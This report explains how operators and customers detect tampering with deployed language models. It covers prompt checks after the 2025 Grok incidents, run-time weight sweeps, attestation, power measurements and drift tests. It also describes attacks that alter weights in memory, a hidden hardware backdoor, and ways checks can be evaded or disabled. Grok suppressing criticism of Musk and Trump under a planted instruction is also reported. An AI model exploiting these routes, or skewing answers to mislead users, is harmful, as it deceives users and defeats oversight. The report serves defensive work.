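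### The three Grok incidents of 2025

The meme came from the last of three incidents that year in which a changed prompt altered Grok's replies on X, Elon Musk's social network.

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February, about a week after Grok 3's release, users noticed that it was avoiding criticism of Musk and Donald Trump. One user asked it to print the instructions it followed when naming the biggest spreader of disinformation on X. eWeek reported that they included "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Grok was naming Trump again by Sunday morning, according to TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions* (2025). xAI does not seem to have said when the line was added, so it is unclear how long it was in effect.

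Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed the change on an employee who had previously worked at OpenAI. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) quotes him as saying that the employee pushed it "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". He also said that code reviewers had missed it. If the change went out in an official release, as this suggests, the loaded prompt would have matched the released one, so a hash comparison would not have detected it. Requiring a second person to approve every changed prompt line might have stopped it. A fixed test question about misinformation would probably have exposed it, since users found it in more or less that way. Babuschkin argued that the system was working as it should because xAI had left its prompts open to inspection, but that is a generous reading, since it left the monitoring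 to the public.

The next change came on 14 May, when Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to questions about baseball salaries and the names of HBO's streaming service. *New York Times* reporter Aric Toler was the first to document it, according to The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025), and CNBC reproduced the replies. In a statement that VentureBeat printed in full, xAI said that someone had changed the prompt without authorisation at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, bypassing the review process. xAI restored the earlier prompt but did not say when it did so or who was responsible for the change.

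Comparing settings would have helped most in this case. If nobody had approved the new instruction, its hash would not have matched any approved version. A service that checked every minute, and stored the approved hash where the editor could not change it, could have raised an alarm by 3:16. xAI promised to publish its prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and set up a monitoring team that would work around the clock.

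A faulty update caused the July incident. According to xAI's account, quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), a change to code that feeds into Grok restored a set of old instructions at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. These included being "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and matching the tone of the post Grok was answering. Grok then echoed extremist posts, wrote antisemitic replies and praised Hitler. xAI says it noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July, when there was already a public outcry, and disabled the bot after the update had been live for 16 hours. Engineers found the lines responsible by experimenting with different parts of the instructions.

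xAI did not describe this change as unauthorised. If it was an approved release, every server would have loaded what the company had released and every hash would have matched. Filling in the template with fixed test values might have revealed the old instructions before release, provided that someone read the result. Otherwise the company needed behaviour tests, including some with hostile posts in the conversation, because the instructions did the most damage when Grok was replying to such posts.

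### Whether xAI kept its promises

xAI did publish prompts. SourcePulse's *grok-prompts*, a page that tracks the GitHub collection, still listed it in May 2026. But publication only helps outsiders if the published text is the text in use. Willison, in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, found that the line about political correctness, which xAI itself blamed for the July incident, did not appear anywhere in the history of its published prompts. He noted that staff updated the collection by hand, and suggested that xAI should make each new prompt appear there automatically when it goes live. Outsiders would still have to trust that the automatic copy was complete.

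The evidence on the monitoring team is less direct. xAI had promised it more than seven weeks before the July update, yet Grok ran with the old instructions through the night and into the next afternoon. Either the team was not fully in place or it was slow to stop the bot, although the worst replies may not have started until the morning. Little public evidence exists about the promised review rule, and the July incident doesn't test it because nobody has claimed that an employee bypassed review that time.

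Even a complete record of prompts would not reveal every cause of a change in a model's answers. By April 2025, Grok had again stopped naming Musk and Trump as the biggest spreaders of misinformation, although xAI said that the prompt had not changed. The Decoder suspects fine-tuning or some adjustment of the output. Different search results could also explain the change, and comparing prompts can't show which explanation is correct.

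Independent inspection of the running system would be stronger evidence than publication. In July 2026, Musk promised to release all of X's source code and let outside auditors confirm that it matches what X runs. RSE Magazine's *Grok Build* casts doubt on this promise because he had promised monthly code updates in January and none had appeared six months later. It is unclear whether the new pledge would extend to Grok's prompts.

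### When the approved change is the problem

A prompt change can do harm even after testing, so the more careful review that the July incident seems to call for would not always be enough. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's prompt that limited the model to 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more. The company wanted to make its new model, Opus 4.7, less wordy, but the line also affected two older models. It was live for four days, and a configuration hash would have matched the whole time.

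Anthropic found the fault by removing lines from the prompt one at a time and running a broader set of tests. It now plans to run such tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and has built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. It will also release changes that might make the model less capable gradually, after a waiting period. Gradual release limits how many people a bad line can affect before somebody notices. It also means the monitoring service has to track two approved versions for longer, so the ticket has to state which servers or users should have each one.

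## Checking the model while it runs in memory

A server copies the approved weights from disk into GPU memory and runs the model from that copy until the next restart. Checks on files and settings do not cover this copy. If a weight changes in memory, the files on disk still match their manifest, and the server may keep using the altered weight for weeks.

### How weights change after loading

Some changes are accidental. A memory cell can wear out, or a particle from a cosmic ray can flip a bit from 0 to 1. *LM-Fix* (2025) presents a way to detect and repair such errors in language models, and notes that the error rate rises with the amount of memory a model needs.

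The effect depends on which bit flips. FP16, a common 16-bit format, uses one bit for a weight's sign, five for its exponent (the scale of the number) and ten for its digits. Flipping the last digit bit changes the weight by 0.1% at most. Flipping the top exponent bit from 0 to 1 normally multiplies the weight by 2^16, or 65,536, so a weight of 0.05 becomes about 3,277. One value that large can make the other values the network adds to it negligible.

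Attackers can also flip bits deliberately. Rowhammer is a weakness in memory chips that lets a program flip bits it has no permission to change. Reading some rows of memory very rapidly can disturb the electrical charge in nearby rows. *GPUHammer* (Lin, Qu and Saileshwar, 2025) was the first demonstration of this on a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000 with 48 GB of GDDR6 memory. The researchers found eight bits they could flip and used four of them against five image-recognition networks stored in FP16.

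Two of the four flips hit the top exponent bit of a weight. In the worst of 50 attempts on each network, a single flip cut ResNet50's accuracy from 80.26% to 0.02% and that of the other four networks to 0.12% or less. On average, though, eight attempts were enough to destroy over 99% of the accuracy. The two flips that hit the digits lowered accuracy by at most 0.08 percentage points.

The attack works only if the attacker can run a program on the same GPU as the victim, as can happen when cloud customers take turns on one card, and the card's error correction is off. The same methods produced no bit flips on an A100 data-centre GPU or an RTX 3080 laptop GPU. Those GPU models may still be vulnerable, because individual chips vary and later attacks have been much stronger.

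An operator would soon notice a model that got almost everything wrong. *SilentStriker* (2025) describes a bit-flip attack on language models that is harder to notice because it makes the answers less correct but keeps them fluent. Customers would probably mistake the errors for ordinary hallucinations.

### What error-correcting memory can do

Error-correcting memory (ECC) stores extra bits with each block of data, so the hardware can detect and correct a flipped bit. On the A6000 it takes up 6.5% of the memory, and *GPUHammer* measured a slowdown of 3% to 10% in machine-learning programs. If the bank ran its 140 GB model on four of these cards, ECC would reduce the space left for customers' conversations from 52 GB to about 40 GB. The protection seems worth the lost memory and speed, but systems with this kind of memory leave ECC off by default.

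NVIDIA recommends ECC as the main defence against Rowhammer on GPUs, and it stopped the attacks known in 2025. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026) then introduced a much stronger attack. With ECC off, it produced 72,000 to 377,000 bit flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA workstation cards, compared with 16 per gigabyte in *GPUHammer*. With that many flips, two or three sometimes fall in the same 16-byte block, which is more than ECC can correct.

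| Flipped bits in one 16-byte block | What the GPU does | What the operator can see |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Corrects the bit and continues | A higher count of corrected errors |
| 2 | Detects the error but cannot correct it; stops all running programs | A crash, and a GPU that needs a reset |
| 3 or more | May "correct" the data to a wrong value and continue | Possibly nothing |

With ECC on, the attack caused an uncorrectable error on the A6000 about once an hour. A cloud system can take up to 20 minutes to recover from each error. Lin and colleagues also used multi-bit errors to gain administrator rights while ECC was on. An intruder with those rights could rewrite the weights directly.

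ECC is still worth having because it corrects single-bit flips, which make up most accidental errors, and counts them. If a card that normally corrects a few errors a year corrects thousands in an hour, it is either failing or under attack. In both cases, the operator should remove it from service, then check who else was using it.

The tools that report these errors can also fail. Help Net Security's *High-severity NVIDIA vulnerability lets unauthenticated attackers crash GPU monitoring* (2026) describes a flaw in DCGM Exporter, an NVIDIA program that publishes a GPU's temperature, workload and error events. Anyone who could reach the program over the network could crash it without logging in. The security firm Lava found more than 2,000 servers that exposed it to the internet, and about a quarter of them also exposed the debugging addresses that make the crash possible. Operators should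 treat it as an alarm if a GPU's error reports stop arriving.

### Changes made through the server's own hardware

An intruder who controls part of the server can change a model's weights in memory without having to flip bits by disturbing them. On 29 October 2026, CNN reported that the security firm Eclypsium had altered a chatbot's answers this way. According to the report, published by Scripps News as *AI hardware can be hacked so chatbots provide dangerous answers, research shows*, the change vastly increased the probability one model gave for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. In another test, a model told a user with chest pain to stay at home instead of going to hospital.

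Eclypsium used an NVIDIA computing platform and says the method could work on other hardware. CNN does not name the GPU or the models, or give the probabilities before and after, so it is hard to judge how precisely an attacker could steer a model this way. Two outside specialists who reviewed the findings for CNN called them credible.

The attack goes through one of two small computers inside the server, either the data processing unit (DPU), which handles networking and security tasks for the main processor, or the baseboard management controller (BMC), which lets staff manage the server remotely. The attacker needs network access to one of them, and certain security settings have to be off. The change then takes less than a minute. NVIDIA told CNN that the industry already knew of such scenarios and that strong memory access protections can block them. Eclypsium replied that this depends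 on how operators configure the protections.

In the talk *Bootkit in front of a bootkit*, Eclypsium researcher Lyakhov describes a similar route in more technical detail. He bypassed the secure startup of NVIDIA's BlueField-3 DPU and used the DPU to reach the host server's memory. This may be part of the work that CNN reported, but CNN's account does not mention BlueField. The other route also looks realistic, since NVIDIA's own security team found 18 vulnerabilities in BMC software that is common in modern data centres. The bank can make both routes harder to use by keeping the management network separate and confirming that the memory protections are on.

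### Sweeping the weights for changes

A run-time weight check can detect a lasting change whether it came from a fault, Rowhammer or a compromised server. After the server loads and verifies the model, a program splits the weights into groups, computes a small checksum for each group and stores the checksums separately. While the model is in use, the program recomputes each group's checksum in order and compares it with the stored one. If they differ, the program restores the group from a clean copy of the model and records the event.

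With 512 weights in each group, the bank's model would have about 137 million groups. Four-byte checksums would take up 0.55 GB, or 0.4% of the model's size. The simplest checksum is the sum of the weights in a group, but it misses changes that cancel out, such as one weight rising by 64 and another falling by 64. A checksum that also depends on a secret key is safer, because an attacker without the key can't work out which changes would cancel.

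RADAR, a 2021 scheme for image-recognition networks, was an early version of this idea. It computed a very short signature for each group of weights during inference and set the whole group to zero if the signature was wrong. This removed the dangerous large values without needing a clean copy, though the network lost some accuracy.

The speed of the check determines how long an altered weight can stay in use undetected. At 5 GB a second, a sweep through 140 GB takes 28 seconds. A lasting change goes undetected for up to 28 seconds, and for 14 seconds on average, since it is equally likely to happen at any point in the sweep. If the assistant sends ten answers a second, an average of about 140 answers will have used the altered weight before the check detects it, or 280 at worst.

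A sweep can miss a temporary change. If an attacker alters a group and restores it *d* seconds later, where *d* is less than 28, the chance that the sweep reads the group before it is restored is *d*/28. For a change that lasts 7 seconds, this is 25%. Sweeping twice as fast would halve the average delay and double that chance, but it would use twice as much of the GPU's memory bandwidth.

*SilentStriker* says that scanning billions of weights is too demanding to be practical, and that this is why detection has shifted to monitoring a model's output. That may be true of the small devices it discusses, but it seems too strong for servers. If a model uses all its weights for every token, the GPU already reads all of them each time it generates a token. A data-centre GPU can read its memory at 2,000 GB a second or more, so a sweep at 5 GB a second would use at most 0.25% of that capacity, plus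 some processing time to compute the checksums.

*BitFlipScope* (2025) describes an earlier scheme that identifies the most sensitive weights and checks only those. It encodes them with a secret key into a short code and repeatedly compares this code with a stored one. This is faster than checking every weight but leaves the rest unprotected.

*LM-Fix* feeds the model a fixed test vector (a list of numbers) during operation or at scheduled times, and compares the output values with the recorded ones. Because one pass uses most of the weights, a single comparison can cover far more than one group of weights. But rounding can vary with batch size and hardware, so the operator has to keep both the same for every test or allow a margin of error, which could hide small changes.

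A test like this shows that something changed, but not where. *BitFlipScope* describes how to locate the damage afterwards. With a clean reference model, the method can narrow the fault down to a layer or even a bit, but without one it can only identify the block of layers. Group checksums identify the damaged group immediately, which makes repairs quick because only that group's 1,024 bytes need reloading. Reloading the bank's whole model would take 70 seconds.

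The repair does not remove the cause, so if the same card keeps producing mismatches, the operator should stop using it and keep the altered groups for investigators. A few scattered single-bit errors would suggest a hardware fault, while thousands of changed weights in one layer would suggest that someone with write access altered them.

The sweep is only as trustworthy as the machine that runs it. An intruder who can change code and data in a server's memory, as Eclypsium did, could also switch off the checker or replace its checksums. NVIDIA promotes its newer BlueField-4 DPUs as a place to run security software, because they are isolated from the host and keep working if an intruder takes it over. It says that attackers cannot tamper with or bypass this protection. Lyakhov's success against the previous generation suggests that operators should not rely on that claim. They would do better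 to have a separate machine watch the checker and raise an alarm if its results stop arriving.

### Attestation, step by step

Attestation gives an operator evidence about the machine itself. Suppose the bank rents servers from a cloud company and wants to confirm that each one runs the approved software and model. The attestation process has five parts.

It starts with measured boot. Each program in the startup sequence hashes the next one before running it, and the hardware adds that hash to a protected register:

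*R_new = H(R_old ‖ h)*

where *h* is the hash of the next program, ‖ joins the two values together and *H* is a hash function such as SHA-256. Software can add to the register but cannot set it to a value of its choice, so a tampered program cannot erase the record of its own loading. A change to any program, or to their order, gives a different final value.

The server then reads everything else from a read-only disk image. The image's creator divides it into blocks, often of 4,096 bytes, and hashes each one. They then hash these hashes in groups, repeating the process until a single root hash remains, which the measured boot records. The bank's 140 GB of weights would fill about 34 million blocks, with four levels of hashes above them. The server checks each block against this tree of hashes when reading it, and refuses any block that does not match. This closes the gap that a simple file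 check leaves between verification and use.

The software runs inside a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the processor encrypts and shields so that even the cloud company's administrators can't read or change it. A GPU in confidential mode receives the weights over an encrypted link and blocks the host from accessing the memory that holds them. *GPUHammer* points out that NVIDIA's version gives one virtual machine the whole GPU. Another customer therefore can't run the program that the paper's attack would need on that GPU.

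Next, the bank's verifier, a program on a machine that the bank trusts, requests a report and sends a random number. The processor puts the number and its measurements into the report and signs it with a key that the chipmaker has certified. The GPU signs a similar report about its own firmware and settings. The random number prevents anyone from reusing an old report.

Finally, the verifier checks the signatures and the random number, rejects firmware with known flaws, and compares the measurements with published values. Outsiders can recompute those values if the supplier releases the disk image, or source code that always builds into the same image. The report should also include a hash of the server's public encryption key. Without it, the bank could verify one server and then unknowingly send its customers' questions to another. If every check passes, the verifier can release the key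 that decrypts the weights.

Attestation can also help a firm that rents a model through an API. If the supplier publishes the expected values and lets customers request reports, the firm can check the supplier's servers directly instead of judging the model only by its answers.

### What a signed report proves about the model

A matching report shows that a genuine chip started the approved software. It also identifies the model if the weights are part of the verified disk image, because the root hash covers every byte of them. If the server downloads the weights after startup, the report shows only that the approved loading program ran. That is still good evidence if the program refuses any weights that do not match a signed manifest, but otherwise the server could have loaded any model.

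The report also describes the machine as it was at startup, so if the bank asks for another report a week later, it gets a new signature on the same measurements, even if bits in the weights have flipped since then. The bank still needs ECC and a sweep to detect those flips. If the disk image includes the sweeping program, the report shows that the server started the approved version.

Published physical attacks can also defeat these protections. Wombatech's *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses* (2025) reports one that works against the latest versions from NVIDIA, AMD and Intel. All three companies exclude physical attacks from their guarantees.

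Even without such an attack, the verifier has to trust the chip's design. Help Net Security's *A hardware neural network backdoor that hides in plain sight* (2026) describes HAMLOCK, a backdoor that researchers at the Universities of Tennessee and Florida split between a model and a custom chip. They changed the weights of at most three neurons (the network's basic units) to make them produce unusually high values when an image contained a trigger. A small circuit in the chip detected those values, and a second circuit forced the wrong answer.

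The simplest version of the attack made the model misclassify every image containing the trigger when it ran on the malicious chip, but less than 1% of them on ordinary hardware, where two tools for detecting tampered models also found no sign of tampering. Checking the weights against a manifest from the original developer would still reveal the change, unless the attacker supplied both the model and the chip. The demonstration used image-recognition models on custom chips of the kind found in phones and cars, and does not show that anyone has done this to a data-centre GPU.

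### Checking a small device through its power use

*Michscan* (Paul and Zuzak, 2025) measures a device's power consumption from outside, so it doesn't rely on the device's own report. It is for small models in devices such as sensors, wearables and medical equipment. The buyer of such a device may be unable to hash the model's weights because the model is licensed and the seller keeps them secret. But the buyer can still measure the processor's electrical activity, which differs slightly when the weights are different.

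They tested the idea on an STM32F303RC, a small microcontroller with an ARM Cortex-M4 processor. They gave the model the same test input each time and measured the voltage across a resistor in the chip's power supply. The raw measurements were so noisy that a single recording from an altered model looked like one from the original. The difference became visible after they applied a filter that kept only a narrow band around 225 kHz, where this chip's computing activity showed up.

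Before deployment, the researchers made 500 recordings of the unaltered model and picked one at random as a template. They then used the Pearson correlation to measure how closely each of the other 499 matched it. The correlation is 1 when two curves rise and fall together perfectly and near 0 when they are unrelated. These 499 values show how much the recordings vary when nothing has changed. Checking the device later requires as few as five new recordings, which are compared with the same template.

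The Mann-Whitney U test then estimates whether the new values come from the same distribution as the old ones. It ranks all 504 values from lowest to highest, adds up the ranks of the five new ones to get *R*, and calculates

*U = n₁n₂ + n₁(n₁ + 1)/2 − R*

where *n₁* is 5 and *n₂* is 499. If the model has not changed, the new values should be scattered among the old ones, and *U* should be around 1,248. If the new values are the five lowest, *R* is 15 and *U* reaches its maximum of 2,495. The probability of this happening by chance is about 1 in 266 billion, which is why five recordings can be enough. Paul and Zuzak raise an alarm when the probability is below 10⁻⁵, although they also write the threshold as 10⁻⁵ per cent, which is a hundred times stricter.

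They tested the method on four small models, using three kinds of alteration: a backdoor that required retraining the whole model, fine-tuning of the last layer on wrongly labelled data, and a simulated bit-flip attack on four values in the last layer. They tested 100 altered versions of each kind for each model, 1,200 in total, and ran 400 tests on unaltered models. The method detected every alteration and gave no false alarms.

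These are strong results, but 400 tests are too few to establish a very low false alarm rate. With no false alarms in 400 independent tests, the true rate could be as high as about 0.75% (at 95% confidence), or around 65 false alarms a year for a device checked every hour. The calculated probability also assumes that the five recordings vary independently, but a hot day or an ageing component could shift all five in the same direction. Paul and Zuzak acknowledge that such causes can trigger an alarm and that the method cannot distinguish them from tampering.

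Each device needs its own template, and the owner must record a new one after every approved update. The method assumes the device runs one application at a time, unlike a GPU server with many customers in each batch. Cloud customers can't measure the power use of the servers they rent. Paul and Zuzak suggest the method could work in the cloud if providers offered detailed enough power readings, but they did not test it on anything larger than a microcontroller.

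## Testing the served model with fixed inputs

A customer who rents a model through an API cannot hash its files, read its memory or measure its power use, but can send it the same questions every day and check whether the answers have changed. These questions are called fixed test inputs, or canaries. Operators with their own servers can use them too. The test covers everything between the request and the reply, so it can reveal a bug in the inference software even when every checksum matches. The main difficulty is that the answers vary even when nobody has changed anything.

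### Why an unchanged model gives different answers

Some of the variation is deliberate. At temperatures above 0, random sampling might make the bank's assistant output "Yes, with a 2% fee" on Monday and "Yes, for a 2% fee" on Tuesday.

Even at temperature 0, the order in which a GPU adds numbers can change a model's answer, as in the Thinking Machines experiment. For example, a computer that keeps only three significant digits would calculate (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 as 100, because it rounds away each 0.4 in turn, but 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) as 101.

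*DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) describes another cause of variation in outputs, which arises in mixture-of-experts models. These models send each token through only a few of their many sub-networks. Each sub-network has limited capacity, so a token's route can depend on other customers' requests in the same batch. A large provider may also send two successive requests to different types of GPU.

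The probabilities behind the answers fluctuate in the same way. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 for two weeks. The probability of each possible first token moved up and down around a steady average. An alarm for every difference would therefore go off all the time. In an unchanged model, the distribution of answers (which answers are possible and how often each comes up) stays roughly constant. Most of the methods below collect a baseline batch of answers and a later batch, then test whether both could have come from the same distribution.

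### Repeating a benchmark

The simplest method is to give the model the same test questions at intervals and compare its scores. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on seven kinds of task, including maths, programming and medical exams. GPT-4's accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, about what random guessing would score. GPT-3.5 became much better at the same task.

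The usual objection to the study is that GPT-4's apparent loss of arithmetic ability was a change in behaviour. Chen and colleagues themselves attribute part of the fall to the June version being less likely to reason step by step when the prompt asked for it. A model that answers immediately can get a number wrong that it would have got right by working through the steps. The objection seems fair, but it matters less for integrity monitoring, since a customer whose software depended on the March behaviour had a problem either way. The bigger limitation for monitoring is that OpenAI openly offered the two models as different versions, so the study did not detect a hidden change.

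*ChatLog* (2023) came closer to continuous monitoring. It records ChatGPT's answers to questions from 21 benchmarks, collected monthly and daily so that researchers could plot the scores over time. DailyBench, a later project, tested five models four times a day but stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day in total. That is $365 a year for each model, which a bank could afford for its one assistant but a watchdog with 200 endpoints probably could not.

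A score also doesn't show which questions the model got right. A model that gets 70 out of 100 right might get a different 70 right next month, and its score would be the same. Many audits use short questions at temperature 0, which mainly reveals the most likely answer, but customers usually read longer answers sampled at a higher temperature.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare the text of the answers without marking them right or wrong. Their test needs a measure of how similar two answers are, called a kernel. They tried several and got the best results from a very simple one, which counts the positions where both answers have the same token. The test statistic, known as the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

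*MMD = (average similarity within batch 1) + (average similarity within batch 2) − 2 × (average similarity between the batches)*

Suppose the bank has two baseline answers and two recent ones to its question about using a card in Japan.

| Batch | Answer |
|---|---|
| Baseline | Yes, with a 2% fee |
| Baseline | Yes, for a 2% fee |
| Recent | Yes, there is a charge |
| Recent | Yes, there is a fee |

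If each word is one token, the two baseline answers match in four positions out of five, and so do the two recent ones. A baseline answer and a recent one match in 1.5 positions on average. The MMD is therefore 4 + 4 − 2 × 1.5 = 5, whereas two batches from the same distribution would give about 0 on average.

A permutation test can show whether 5 is unusually high. The program regroups the answers without regard to where they came from and recalculates the MMD each time. The *p*-value is the share of all groupings, including the real one, that give a value at least as high as the real one. A very low *p*-value suggests that the model has changed. The two other ways to pair these four answers both give −2.5, so the *p*-value is one third. The real grouping would give the highest value that often by chance, so four answers are too few. Twenty answers can form two groups of ten in 92,378 ways,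 so the *p*-value can be much lower and the evidence much stronger.

In trials, Gao and colleagues asked five open-weight models to continue 25 snippets of Wikipedia in five languages. They collected an average of ten continuations per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long, and accepted a false alarm rate of 5%. The altered versions included quantised copies and copies with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-made. The test's median power, or chance of detecting a real change, was 77.4%. It was much weaker at telling 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones, a difference few customers would mind. It also detected fine-tuning on program code more than half the time, although the snippets were unrelated to code.

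The team flagged the 11 Llama endpoints in an audit of 31 endpoints at nine providers in the summer of 2024. An endpoint failed if it differed from both the 32-bit and the 16-bit version of Meta's weights in at least half of ten repeated tests. Every Perplexity endpoint failed. On the Wikipedia task, Perplexity's copy of Llama 3 8B was about as far from Meta's original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was, and its answers seemed less varied. Only two of the nine providers disclosed any technique that would alter the output.

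All of Together AI's endpoints passed. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded that company. The paper discloses this and says he did the work in his role at Stanford and Together saw no results before publication. A failed test doesn't mean the answers are worse. On a programming task, the MMD explained only about 39% of the variation in the accuracy gap between endpoints.

Each audit cost less than $1, even at the most expensive endpoint. That is cheap for an occasional check, but the cost adds up for a customer who repeats the audit every few hours to detect changes quickly.

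An agent is a system that calls tools such as a search engine or a calculator, and its choice of tool may matter more than its wording. *AgentProv* applies the MMD to these choices. Its kernel is 1 if two responses to the same prompt template contain the same choice and 0 otherwise, so the statistic becomes the squared distance between the two models' lists of choice frequencies. If the reference model searches 70% of the time and calculates 30% of the time, while the served model splits evenly, the value for that template is 0.2² + 0.2² = 0.08. Tool use does differ between providers. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests by Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K2, in which some vendors' copies of the model were only 61% to 72% similar to the reference in how they called tools.

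### Tracking log probabilities

Some APIs return the text along with log probabilities, which are the logarithms of the most likely tokens' probabilities. A token with a probability of 61%, for example, has a log probability of about −0.5. These numbers contain far more information than the chosen token. A customer who sees them may need only a few answers to notice that a token's probability has fallen from 61% to 54%. With only the text, the customer would need about 800 answers from before the change and 800 from after it to have an 80% chance of noticing.

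The method of Chauvin and colleagues is to send the letter "x", request one token of output and record the log probabilities of the top tokens. After ten requests from each period, the program averages each token's log probability and computes

*S = (1/n) Σ |a_i − b_i|*

where *a_i* is the average for token *i* in the first period, *b_i* is its average in the second, and *n* is the number of different tokens seen. If a token is missing from one response's list, the program gives it the lowest value in that list, since its true value cannot be higher.

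Suppose three tokens averaged −0.50, −1.40 and −3.10 last week, and −0.62, −1.25 and −3.13 this week. The differences are 0.12, 0.15 and 0.03, so *S* is 0.10. A permutation test then mixes the 20 responses, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recalculates *S* each time. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.10 or more, the *p*-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

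The team built a benchmark called TinyChange to find out how small a change the method could detect. It produces 58 altered versions of a model, from barely different to badly damaged. Some were fine-tuned for 1 to 512 steps, with one real conversation per step, including some with LoRA, which takes less compute because it trains only an adapter. Others had a share of their weights removed (pruning) or random noise added to every weight. The team applied TinyChange to five open-weight models, giving 290 versions, and mixed the test prompts with simulated traffic to reproduce the usual rounding differences.

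The study compared log-probability tracking with Model Equality Testing and with 100 multiple-choice algebra questions from MMLU, a common benchmark. The main measure was the AUC, the probability that a test gives a higher score to a randomly chosen changed model than to an unchanged one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Smallest share of pruned weights it detected reliably | Cost of hourly sampling for a year |
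|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864–0.958) | 1/1,024 or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 (0.802–0.944) | 1/16 | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612–0.731) | 1/2 | $146 |

The methods differ more clearly in cost than in AUC, where the intervals for the first two overlap. Model Equality Testing does worse here than in its own trials largely because many TinyChange alterations are much smaller than a 4-bit quantisation. The same researchers designed both the benchmark and the winning method, so an independent comparison would be useful.

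The yearly costs cover one answer to each prompt every hour, but a full test needs ten answers to each prompt from each period. A customer paying $0.14 a year would therefore wait ten hours for a complete new batch, which is still fast enough for most purposes.

The team then tracked 189 commercial endpoints at ten providers every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which customers might expect to be more stable. In one case the probabilities stayed the same but the tokens attached to them changed, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

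The team had no ground truth to confirm any of the 37. When it asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks AI did not reply, and Lambda and Nebius AI declined to give details, although Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. To limit false alarms, the team compared each day's responses with the previous day's and counted a change only if *S* was at least 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. An *S* of 1.0 means a typical token became about 2.7 times more or less likely. The example above, with an *S* of 0.10, would not have counted, so the survey probably missed many small changes of the kind the method can detect in the laboratory.

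Of 710 working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, 164 (23%) returned log probabilities. For the rest, a customer has to work with text alone.

### Border inputs

Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) achieved similar sensitivity from text alone in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*. Their method, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied.

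The tie matters because a low temperature magnifies small differences between scores. Suppose two tokens have equal scores, and a small change to the weights raises one score by 0.01. At a temperature of 1, that token's probability rises from 50% to 50.25%, which is too small a change to notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises from 50% to 99.995%. Answers that used to be split between the two tokens are now almost always the same, which a few requests can reveal. If one token had started a full point ahead, it would have been chosen practically every time at this temperature, both before and after the change.

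For two tokens, where one has probability *p*, the mathematics is short. When the gap between their scores changes slightly, *p* changes by *p*(1 − *p*)/*T* for each unit of the gap. The variance of a single sampled answer is *p*(1 − *p*). Squaring the first quantity and dividing by the second gives a signal-to-noise ratio of

*p(1 − p) / T²*

At *T* = 1, a tied pair has a ratio of 0.25 and a pair one point apart has a ratio of 0.20, so the choice of prompt hardly matters. At *T* = 0.1, the ratios are 25 and 0.005. As the temperature approaches 0, the ratio for the tied pair grows without limit and the other ratio approaches 0. The paper proves a more general version for any number of tokens.

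Exact ties should almost never occur between real numbers, but computers store the scores with so few digits that some come out equal. Rounding differences between batches can also change which score is higher in a near-tie. These small errors make exact comparison impossible, but they also help create the prompts that B3IT needs.

The program first looks for border inputs by sending random prompts, each about one token long, three times at temperature 0 and keeping those that produce more than one answer. Three attempts will miss a quarter of the prompts whose two possible answers are equally likely, but trying another prompt is usually more efficient than making a fourth attempt. Chauvin and colleagues calculate that four attempts would be better only if over 75% of candidates were border inputs. The program then sends each chosen prompt 50 times to record a baseline.

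In the second stage, the program sends the same prompts again and compares the answers with the baseline. The simplest rule is to raise an alarm if a token appears in one batch but not in the other. Suppose the baseline for one prompt is 25 answers of "Yes" and 25 of "The", and the program takes three new samples from the unchanged model. All three will be "Yes" one time in eight and "The" one time in eight, so the rule will raise a false alarm a quarter of the time. An operator who checked every hour would get about 2,190 false alarms a year.

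Averaging over several prompts solves most of this problem. For each prompt, the program computes the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the old and new frequencies. With a 25–25 baseline, three new samples give a distance of 1/6 if they split two to one and 1/2 if they are identical. For an unchanged model, the average over five such prompts is about 0.25, and it reaches 0.5 only if each prompt gives three identical answers. If the prompts are independent, an unchanged model reaches 0.5 by chance once in 1,024 checks, or eight or nine times a year with hourly checks, while a model whose change has broken all five ties reaches it on every check.

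A threshold of exactly 0.5 would be too strict if a change broke only four of the ties. An operator could lower it so that four prompts with identical answers were enough, but the false alarm rate would rise to 1.6%. In the experiments, five prompts with ten samples each worked better than one prompt with 50 samples and cost the same. The team chose five prompts with three samples each to balance accuracy and cost.

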